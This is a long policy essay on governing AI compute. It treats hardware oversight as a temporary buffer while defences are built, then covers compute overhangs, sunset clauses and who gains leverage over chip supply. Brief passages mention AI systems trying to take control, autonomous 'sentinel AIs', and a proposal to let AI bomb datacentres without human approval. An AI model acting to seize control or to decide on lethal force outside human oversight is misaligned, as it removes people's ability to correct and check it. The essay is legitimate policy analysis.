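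A government could try to catch single copies of a dangerous model by requiring owners to register smaller numbers of chips. A threshold of 13 H100s would affect university departments and small companies but still miss models that run on one or two chips. Requiring registration of every chip would give up the privacy that hardware oversight is meant to protect. Against someone who already has a copy, governments would have to rely mainly on defences that work regardless of the attacker's hardware.

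## Hardware oversight as a temporary measure while defences are built

It takes years to build defences that work whatever hardware an attacker has. Many supporters of hardware oversight therefore present it as a temporary measure that delays the spread of a dangerous capability until people are ready for anyone to be able to get it. This claim is weaker than the claim that governments can control AI indefinitely, and because training costs are falling, it is also much easier to defend. The approach still works only if the delay is long enough and someone uses it to build the defences.

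### The compute governance era

In the introduction to *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a June 2023 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2023) write that in "a decade or two" a home computer could do work that once needed an AI supercomputer. They say that tracking every dangerous collection of chips would then be impractical and invasive. Heim, who co-wrote much of the research on overseeing compute, told Wiblin that stopping access forever would be a very high burden, and that overseeing compute provides a few more years.

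Neither Wiblin nor Heim liked what might come after hardware oversight. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs", run by governments or large companies, that would watch the whole internet and intervene when somebody began to misuse a weaker model, acting too fast for people to take part in the decisions. Heim thought that defence might turn out to be more manual, and that few people would want to do harm anyway. The introduction still calls the prospect "more terrifying than reassuring". Sentinel AIs would also be mass surveillance, so if they replaced hardware oversight, it would only have postponed Bostrom's Panopticon.

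Pilz, Heim and Brown want the largest developers, which usually reach new capabilities first, to test for dangers and share what they find, so that governments can prepare before smaller developers catch up. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues warn that limiting access to a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses as well as bad ones. They recommend also reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

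In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between the first leading model with a dangerous capability and the point when bad actors can get a model that has it too. She was answering Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep such models from terrorists by controlling chips, protecting weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner accepts these measures as a way to gain time, but thinks that trying to prevent access indefinitely would be both ineffective and bad for freedom. As an analogy, she imagines a nuclear bomb that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

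Vitalik Buterin reaches a similar position from a strong dislike of central control. In a 2023 essay he argued for *defensive acceleration*, or speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. In January 2025, in "d/acc: one year later", he also proposed temporarily restricting industrial-scale AI hardware if milder measures such as legal liability seemed too weak. Large AI machines would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. One set of signatures would cover every machine in the world, so the signatories could not stop a rival's chips and spare their own. Buterin wanted the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

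### When the delay is long enough

A simple model shows what the bridge needs. Suppose that work on defences begins as soon as experts can reliably forecast a dangerous capability. Defences will be ready in time if

W + L + B > D

where W is the time from the forecast to the first model with the capability, L is the time from that model to wide availability without controls, B is the extra delay that oversight adds, and D is the time it takes to deploy defences. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer, and they correspond to W and B. She wants better forecasts of specific capabilities, and limited efforts to slow their spread, such as keeping new models private for a while. If work on defences starts only when the first model appears, W drops out.

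L is small when companies publish strong models. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos in 6 to 12 months if trends held. Counting from March, when METR was already testing an early version of Mythos, the total lag would be about 10 to 16 months. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated a shorter average lag, around three months on its index of general capability.

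If nobody published or stole the weights, outsiders would have to train an equivalent model themselves. At the rates of progress described earlier, the cost of training one would fall from $100 million to $100,000 in 1.5 to 4.6 years. Secure weights and a ban on publication might therefore add between two months and almost four years. Preventing the first dangerous training run would add more.

Plan A aims for a longer delay. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 without a deal, so postponing it until 2040 would delay it by ten years. Besides the secret project on hidden chips discussed earlier, Astral Codex Ten names two things that could end the delay early. The first is academic-grade hardware that can train dangerous AI, which the post says is "a few decades" away. Scattered supercomputers would then be impossible to track. The second is the failure of the treaty, which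 might happen sooner. The post notes that the START and New START arms-control treaties lasted a few decades between them, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

The estimate of a few decades is hard to reconcile with the rates of algorithmic progress in the published studies. Even at the slowest of those rates, 32 H100s could do the work of a 10^26 FLOP run after little more than six years. Plan A would restrict which new algorithms companies may use, which should slow this trend, but it would also publish all the research. Its deadline for scattered hardware therefore depends on how well governments can stop people from using methods that anyone can read about.

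### Software patching against AI cyberattacks

Defences against hacking have fairly good prospects, because defenders can use the same tools as attackers and get them earlier. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's abilities in cybersecurity double every five months. At that rate, if open models lag by 10 to 16 months, the leading models will be four to nine times as capable as Mythos by this measure when an open model matches it. As of July, Anthropic had voluntarily kept Mythos from the public, so a buffer of this kind already existed.

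Finding and repairing software flaws has become cheap. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that do both. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws, though planted flaws may be easier to find.

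Installing the repairs takes much longer. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. The WannaCry attack exploited the same flaw 59 days later and hit more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The UK's National Audit Office found that every infected health service organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. A repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw. AI makes that comparison faster, so publishing thousands of repairs at once would endanger anyone slow to install them.

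The result therefore differs by type of machine. Phones and browsers update themselves, so D might be two or three months, well within the lag of open models. If replacing or isolating old equipment in hospitals and power stations took four years, and work started only when the first dangerous model appeared, open models would match it about three years before the work was finished. Keeping the weights secret would cover the four years only if efficiency improved at about the slowest estimated rate.

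Disconnecting old machines from the internet would be quicker than replacing them. Toner also suggests a large programme to train infrastructure operators, incentives to build the best models into defensive software before attackers get equivalents, and plans for recovering from a major attack. She stresses that she is not a cybersecurity expert and offers these as examples.

### Screening, stockpiles and clean air against engineered pathogens

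The warning about biological weapons came early. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. Her evidence included OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. By the end of 2026, more than a year and a half of that buffer had passed, and governments had made little use of it.

*DNA-synthesis screening* is the defence closest to the attacker. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, and it affects laboratories far more than the public. Biden's executive order led to a framework that steered federally funded researchers towards suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

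Screening software also needs regular updates. Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software missed many of them. After an update, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Customers could also evade screening by splitting an order among several suppliers, as developers could split a training run, or by buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA.

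Vaccines probably cannot arrive before a new pathogen spreads. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine only in December. Protective equipment can fill that gap if governments have bought it beforehand. At the start of 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 respirators, but officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

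Cleaning indoor air doesn't require knowing which pathogen is coming. A 2023 standard from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, calls for about 30 cubic feet of clean air a minute for each office worker during an outbreak. A portable filter that supplies 300 cubic feet a minute would serve ten people. Protecting 100 million people would take 10 million filters, which would cost about $3 billion at $300 each, excluding installation and replacement parts.

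These sums are small compared with the cost of AI datacentres, so D depends mostly on when governments begin. Enforcing universal screening might take one or two years after a law passes, filling a stockpile two or three, and equipping most buildings five or more. None of these would reliably be finished within 10 to 16 months. A government that had begun at the warning in 2025 could have finished the screening and the stockpile before the end of 2028. After getting a model, people with bad intentions would still need materials and laboratory skill, which gives defenders some extra time, though nobody has measured well how much.

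### Threats for which the buffer is no use

Some dangers may have no adequate defence. Biologists have warned about *mirror life*, bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. If such an organism could spread through the environment, masks and filters would offer little lasting protection, so the only safe option would be to stop anyone from making it.

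Permanent prevention is easier when it can rely on controlling a scarce physical material, as with nuclear weapons. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously costly. Synthetic DNA and specialised biological supplies might be the equivalent materials for preventing mirror life. A government could then relax its controls on chips but would have to keep those on DNA suppliers, much as Bostrom suggested.

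Toner does not claim that adaptation would work against an AI system that tries to take control. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. Plan A would instead use its ten years mainly to learn how to make AI systems trustworthy. Around 2040 it would give trusted systems the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while governments, elected or not, kept control of policy. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that its authors give it or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does.

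The buffer may also be too short for threats that people could defend against. Toner worries that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. There would then be no lag, and controlling new training runs would not help. Several dangers could also arrive together, with the same officials responsible for all of them. She still thinks it is better to make the most of the time than to restrict access, and this seems right for misuse. The argument is weaker for a capability that could kill millions in a single attack, where an extra year might be worth having despite the drawbacks of restricting access.

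### Chips that pile up during a pause

A pause in AI development can make what follows more dangerous if factories keep making chips in the meantime. Researchers call the unused capacity a *compute overhang*. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares building one up to holding back a fire while filling the city with dry wood. Plan A would restrain algorithmic progress from about 2030 but let the world's compute grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

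Davidson fears an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who feared that a rival was about to start would have a strong reason to go first. Companies would also have a store of published algorithms that they were forbidden to use, and a cheat could adopt them at once.

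How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Davidson says that someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to cause extinction has little to lose from speeding it up. But if the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, and scarce chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the plan could greatly increase that risk.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that the plan's main answer to cheating is *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would put nearly all its datacentres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular messages from the other country to keep working. If one side cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the datacentres near it.

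Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the explosion could be over. The cheat could also copy its model elsewhere or send troops to defend the sites. His biggest worry is that the victim would choose not to act. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here discourage the victim from destroying the cheat's datacentres, because it would then lose its own. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, which by then could be most of the economy. As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the datacentres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies.

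One reply is that his speeds are exaggerated. A participant in the discussion under *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps, such as a week-long experiment, take the same amount of time however many chips are available. A one-day explosion is therefore implausible unless nearly all such delays disappear, though one lasting a few months would still be dangerous.

Letting the legal stock of chips grow also has an advantage, because chips, unlike algorithms, cannot leak to a secret project. If a government hid 1.5 per cent of the world's compute in 2030 and the legal stock then grew 100-fold, the hidden share would fall to about 0.015 per cent. Davidson leans towards the opposite approach of freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly. He is unsure which is safer, partly because large models that reason in readable text may be easier to supervise than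 small, highly optimised ones. His best argument for starting with a freeze is that governments could build more chips later but would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy existing ones.

A brief emergency brake would cause a smaller version of the problem. If the world's compute kept doubling every seven months, as the compute in the largest datacentre has, there would be about 11 times as much after a two-year stop. By Plan A's rule, an intelligence explosion would then go five times as fast. Buyers would probably order fewer chips if they could not use them, so the real increase should be smaller.

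### Making the end credible

Citizens have good reason to doubt that a temporary power will end, since the duties on banks kept growing for decades. *Sunset clauses*, which make a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, have a mixed record.

| Power | Built-in limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British anti-terrorism powers, 1974 | Six months, renewable by Parliament | Parliament renewed or replaced them until a permanent law took over after 2000 |
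| American emergency powers over Iran, 1979 | One year, renewable by the president | Presidents renewed them every year for more than four decades |
| American ban on assault weapons, 1994 | Ten years | Congress let it lapse in 2004 |
| Section 215 of the Patriot Act, covering business records, 2001 | Four years, renewable by Congress | Congress renewed it several times, narrowed it in 2015 and let it lapse in 2020 |
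| British Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Two years | Most of its temporary powers had expired by March 2022 |

Like FinCEN's border orders, the president's emergency powers are easy to prolong, because whoever holds them also renews them. Requiring a legislature to vote on renewal works better, though Britain's anti-terrorism powers became permanent despite regular votes. Britain's pandemic powers ended when the emergency had visibly eased, but compute oversight would be harder to end this way because nobody can see that the danger from AI has passed. Compute rules would also have wealthy and organised opponents, as the assault weapons ban did, and chip companies might get the rules to lapse before the defences were ready.

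An end date is more convincing when paired with a public test of the defences. The Iran deal similarly scheduled some restrictions to end after eight years, or earlier if international inspectors concluded that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. A compute law could set separate milestones for each danger. Restrictions aimed at cyberattacks could end when independent testers, using the best open models, repeatedly failed to break into a random sample of hospitals and power companies. For known pathogens, the test might be that nearly every supplier refused inspectors' disguised orders for dangerous DNA, and that stockpiles had reached a published size.

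If an oversight power ended only when certain milestones were met, it could last forever, since overseers could always say that the defences were not good enough. A law could therefore combine milestones with a final date, after which the legislature would have to pass a new law rather than renew the old one. An international deal also needs rules for who decides that the defences are ready. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A's deal has no actual decision procedures, which would leave it unclear who could declare the work finished.

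Hardware design could strengthen or break the promise that oversight is temporary. Under Buterin's brake, and under the licences that some researchers propose, chips stop unless the authorities keep authorising them, so the authorities keep this power for as long as the chips last. Designers could instead build in an expiry date after which a chip runs without permission, but an owner might try to tamper with the chip's clock or store chips until the date passed. It would be safer to put the expiry date in law and require manufacturers to stop fitting the control to new chips, so that it disappeared over several years as owners replaced their machines.

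The overhang is a reason not to lift all the controls at once. Regulators could raise the limit on training runs in published steps, for example threefold every six months, and pause the increases if testers found a danger the defences could not handle. Fist and colleagues would avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. They also recommend spending on resilience now, which would shorten the time any such apparatus had to last.

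## Who gains power when compute is controlled

Even a temporary scheme gives somebody power while it lasts. Hardware oversight can leave private individuals alone because few organisations make, sell and house AI chips. Critics object to it for the same reason, since whoever controls one of those organisations has leverage over everybody who depends on it. Having fewer suppliers makes oversight work better but also increases that leverage. A university in Jakarta might never have its files inspected and still lose its computers because of a decision made in Washington, where its staff have no vote, or by a supplier that doesn't publish its rules.

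### The power to see and the power to cut off

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how this kind of leverage arises. International networks for money, goods and information tend to develop hubs through which most traffic has to pass. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information on everyone who uses it (the *panopticon effect*) and shut its rivals out (the *chokepoint effect*).

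One of their two main cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange international transfers. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly subpoenaed SWIFT's records, which newspapers revealed only in 2006. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. This was the first time anyone had used the network to exclude a country, and it came a decade after the United States began using it for surveillance.

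To exploit its position at the centre of a network, a state needs domestic institutions that let it give orders to the hub. The United States can oblige internet companies to hand over information, but in 2019 it had no institutions for cutting other countries off the internet. For AI chips it has both powers. The Commerce Department can refuse export licences, and since November 2026 its remote-access rule has required exporters to find out who rents the chips they sell. In this respect, compute is closer to banking than to the internet. Trends Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* calls compute almost a textbook case of both effects.

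*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the idea more broadly, so that any "actor" in the right position can exploit it. This matters for compute because companies hold several of the hubs.

### Nvidia and the companies that resell its chips

Nvidia told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The rule covered only new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

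*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after the American remote-access rule took effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips told *neoclouds*, companies that rent out AI computing, that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule itself requires a licence only above the equivalent of 758 H100s at a datacentre. Like banks that file too many reports, the sellers had more to lose from breaking the rule than from turning away lawful customers. Owners have since put thousands of B300 chips up for sale, many of them meant for datacentres serving Chinese firms.

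Nvidia requires some foreign neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking tool and will check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the tracking requirement or punish those who ignore it. A neocloud in Singapore thus has to satisfy a supplier that can see where its chips are and refuse to sell it more, and it has no public body to appeal to.

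It is unclear how much of this power is Nvidia's own. The company made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October, according to Eastland, so it had little commercial reason to tighten the rules, and it did so while Congress was threatening to legislate. But Nvidia has also shaped the law. Senator Jim Banks told its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his 2025 bill, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Congress dropped the bill.

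The government has intervened in the company as well. Huang resigned in November 2026 over a personal scandal, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors, according to Lau and colleagues. They also cite a New York Times report that Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce agents who had spent months investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Even if it did, a regulator that depends on one dominant company for its information will find it hard to act against that company.

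### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Cloud companies can cut customers off faster than chipmakers can, because they keep the machines their customers use. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services that the unit used. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

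Many people welcomed the decision, but it also meant that a private company had judged part of a state's armed forces and enforced its judgement within weeks, without a court. The decision had limited effect. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A single provider has little power over a customer that its competitors will accept. A government that can give orders to all the providers at once avoids this problem, so its control is more useful against a rogue AI project but also more dangerous to everyone else.

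### American licences as a bargaining tool

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the *AI diffusion rule*, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could buy AI chips with few restrictions. Most other countries would each get a national allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Countries under American arms embargoes would get almost nothing. Poland, a member of both NATO and the European Union, was in the middle group. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May, two days before companies had to comply.

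Individual deals followed. Fudan University's commentary *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes how Commerce approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates had agreed to remove Huawei equipment and invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and said the government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds.

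A draft rule that leaked in March 2026 would have extended this approach to the whole world. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 GB300 chips would have faced light controls, and larger buyers would have needed approval in advance. Above 200,000 chips, the host government would also have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make "matching investment" in American AI. A GB300 is about as fast as the B200 in the earlier example, so 13,000 of them would match the 32,000-H100 cluster that can train a 10^26 FLOP model. The investment requirement would have started at about 15 times that size. Unlike security assurances, investment in American AI could not make the buyer's datacentre safer, so that condition is good evidence that the draft had purposes other than safety.

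The government withdrew the draft within days. Saif Khan, a former Biden official who supports chip controls, had said that the draft's worldwide scope raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that early advocates of overseeing compute worried about misuse by groups such as terrorists, but that American officials had applied the idea almost entirely to China. The 2026 remote-access rule, which sorts customers by nationality, fits this account.

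Supporters of oversight have sometimes treated foreign dependence as an advantage. Egan and Heim wrote that easy access to American computing makes foreign developers more reliant on it and less inclined to build alternatives "with less US oversight". Encouraging this reliance is a sensible way to keep a chokepoint, but it also gives other countries reason to suspect that safety is not the only goal.

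Two of the chip bills that Congress was adding to its annual defence bill in early December 2026 would further increase American control if they became law. The AI Overwatch Act would limit remote access and stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China. Lau and colleagues say the sales ban would be permanent, while Eastland says it would last at least 18 months. Under the Match Act, which covers the machines that make chips, the United States would first negotiate with its allies and then impose its controls on their companies, whatever the allies had agreed to.

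### The Netherlands, Taiwan and China

The Match Act shows how little a country may gain from hosting a chokepoint. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. An earlier draft of the bill would have forbidden ASML's staff to maintain restricted machines there. Under the revised bill, Eastland reports, Dutch engineers would need American permission to repair Dutch machines. The United States claims this authority partly because foreign chipmaking tools contain American technology.

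In September 2025 Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa, which had told it to move its representative office out of Pretoria, and suspended the restrictions two days later when South Africa agreed to talk. The restrictions had nothing to do with AI safety. Taiwan also does not fully control TSMC, since in November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers.

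China's leverage comes from its raw materials and the size of its market. It answered American controls with its own restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, and in 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded datacentres. It has also threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule. The chip ban hurts China in the short run but guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers. Each time a government uses the chip supply to win a trade dispute, its rivals have more reason to build a supply of their own. If Washington uses its control over chips in trade disputes, it could lose that control before needing it against a dangerous AI project.

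### Countries without AI chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, assess a country's control of AI computing by how much is on its territory, which countries' companies own the datacentres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. They studied nine cloud providers that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions counted, or clusters of large datacentres, had AI accelerators. These were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training.

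By that count, about 160 countries have no AI chips in a major public cloud, although some have them in private or government datacentres. Researchers call the three groups of countries the "Compute North", which can develop AI, the "Compute South", which can mainly run it, and the "Compute Desert", which has no meaningful capacity (*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

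A country does not necessarily control the datacentres within its borders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 datacentre projects outside the United States and gives a rough first estimate that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. It notes that the United States could use these operators to regulate chips that are already abroad, which export controls cannot reach. For the host country, this means that another government can give orders to the company running a datacentre on its soil.

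The Fudan commentary objects that the withdrawn draft could have let American officials inspect foreign datacentres and read their operating logs, and it calls the result an American "enclave". Some of this is inference from existing export rules, and a Chinese university is hardly neutral about American controls. But a European government could make the same complaint, and the complaint would be valid for any scheme in which only one country inspects.

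A country in the Compute Desert loses little at first when the United States restricts sales of large clusters, because it could not have afforded them. It would lose more from a ban on new open-weight models, which a ministry or university can run on a few rented or second-hand chips without the developer's permission. So a chip registry is easier to defend to poor countries than Plan A's ban on training new open models after 2030.

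### Power without public rules

Companies would keep much of their power over compute if public oversight were abolished. Five American companies would still own most of the world's AI compute, and no law required Nvidia to set a 51 per cent quota. Customers cannot vote out a company's directors, and a company has no duty to publish its reasons for refusing a sale.

Governments can also use their authority over a dominant company to spread its technology. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly AT&T settled a competition case by agreeing to license nearly 8,000 existing patents without charge. Economists later found that other companies, especially young and small ones, built more on those inventions after the settlement.

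Whether rules on AI concentrate power depends heavily on whom they bind. A limit on training that applied to every leading developer would let the developers behind them catch up, but a limit on only half of the leaders would help the other half pull ahead. Rules that impose the same paperwork on companies of every size favour large ones such as Google over start-ups. New York avoids this by tying its heavier duties to revenue.

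Some companies hold power over compute even without regulation, but that does not justify every power a regulatory scheme might create. Inspectors who count chips give the state information that Nvidia and the cloud companies already have most of. A remote off switch would create a new power, because no company can now stop every AI chip in a foreign country. A government that could do so would have more power than anyone in the unregulated market.

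### Plan A's promise to spread power

The AI Futures Project claims that its plan would leave power less concentrated than the present race. The plan would make companies publish their algorithms and give middle powers a share of the compute, and the project expects it to lead to the ten or so comparable companies mentioned earlier. If nine of them each had a quarter of the leader's compute, the leader would hold 31 per cent of the group's total. If all ten were equal, it would hold 10 per cent. At the end of 2025 the five leading developers each already had at least a quarter of the leader's compute, with SpaceXAI using 36 per cent as much as OpenAI, but all five were American. The main gain would therefore be that more than one country had such companies.

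It is less clear who would make the rules. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI systems to keep learning on the job. American regulators consider this dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. After the two presidents argue, China agrees to a ban if the United States accepts it too. More generally, the participating nations ban whatever a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

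This vagueness is what a critic of the AI Futures Project meant by a deal without decision procedures. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, by contrast, exists so that outcomes can differ from what the stronger party would impose. The critic doubts that either superpower would let other countries cast the deciding vote. He also warns that governments could use the power to destroy each other's datacentres for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by attacking first.

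A co-author of the plan replied that even this loose arrangement would be a large improvement on the present, and that the project would gladly adopt a better one. He was also frustrated that critics assumed people worried about AI safety would happily centralise power, when his team had worked hard to prevent that.

His intentions matter less than the choices of the governments that would carry out the plan. The earlier prediction that they would keep the parts that concentrate power and drop the rest is more convincing for some parts than for others, depending on who would lose and whether they could retaliate:

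- *Published algorithms.* Each superpower would want to see the other's research, so some disclosure would probably survive. But the two could exchange it privately, and the public would have no way to make them publish.
- *Shares for middle powers.* The Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan could threaten to withhold machines, memory or chips, though the Match Act suggests that Washington would try to overrule them. Brazil or Nigeria would have nothing comparable to withhold.
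- *Ten comparable companies.* Foreign governments would insist on having companies of their own. Inside each country, competition would depend on domestic regulators, whom a president could replace.

The critics are therefore probably right about the safeguards for the public and poorer countries, unless governments write them into binding law before handing over any keys. The participant who made the prediction accepted that a determined public could in theory insist on these safeguards, but he strongly doubted that it would.

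### Ways to divide the power

The proposed remedies act on different powers, and governments have tried most of them somewhere, though seldom on AI chips.

| Remedy | Which power it limits | Closest precedent | Tried on AI compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys held by several parties | Cutting off | The key that secures the internet's address system | No |
| Review by courts or outside monitors | Seeing and cutting off | European monitors of American searches of SWIFT data | Hardly |
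| Published rules | Arbitrary refusals | Ordinary legislation | Yes, with frequent reversals |
| International registry | One state's monopoly on seeing | Nuclear inspections | No |
| Public compute | Dependence on private suppliers | Public research supercomputers | Yes, on a small scale |

Sharing keys has worked for years at one global chokepoint, the internet's address system, which the non-profit ICANN coordinates. A master cryptographic key lets computers check that the top level of the system is genuine. Since 2010, at least three of seven volunteers from around the world have had to attend before staff can use the key at either of the two sites that store it. But the volunteers only confirm that staff follow the procedure, whereas the holders of an off switch for chips would have to decide whom to exclude.

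Requiring four out of five key-holders to agree to a halt would stop three governments from shutting out the other two, but any two could then block a halt whether the customer was cheating or innocent. Under Plan A, either superpower could halt the other's datacentres alone, which would protect strongly against cheating but would not prevent a halt made out of spite. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures solve a different problem, because nobody can use them to single out a rival. Requiring five signatures is a weaker check if most of the signatories rely on one of the others for their chips or their defence.

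Courts can help customers where they have jurisdiction. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff, and Microsoft restored its services within days. Customers have less protection from the American government, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. Congress could change that for compute rules. The SWIFT case offers another model, a 2010 agreement under which the EU's police agency Europol checks each American request for European data and independent monitors can block individual searches. Europe obtained these terms only after the secret programme became public.

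Publishing the rules is the easiest protection. Foreign governments and chip companies could criticize the diffusion rule because its national limits were published, but a neocloud can hardly contest a quota it heard about from a salesman. Published rules can still be unstable, though. American policy on selling chips abroad changed direction several times between January 2025 and December 2026, and a government that had built its AI plans on one version had to start again with the next.

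An international registry could separate the power to monitor compute from the power to cut off access to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports violations, but the UN Security Council decides on sanctions. A chip agency on this model could tell all its members where large clusters were but have no power to shut them down. It could still be abused. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. To guard against similar spying, chip inspectors would need equipment that several countries had checked.

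Public compute partly reduces dependence. Britain's Isambard-AI opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a sixth of the number in the 10^26 FLOP example, and the European Commission has planned sites with about 100,000 chips each. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries outside the two superpowers should pool enough compute to make their rules credible and their dependence reversible, without trying to make everything themselves. Brookings (2026) similarly recommends "managed interdependence", with several suppliers and common technical standards so that a country can switch suppliers.

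Most of these projects still buy their chips from Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes the company as a main promoter and beneficiary of the idea that every country needs "sovereign AI". But chips that a country already owns keep working when a supplier refuses to sell more, which gives the country years to find another supplier. Licences that expire unless a foreign authority renews them would take away that protection. A small country would therefore have good reason to accept inspections of its public datacentre but refuse an off switch. The exception would be if it or countries it trusted held enough of the keys to block a shutdown.
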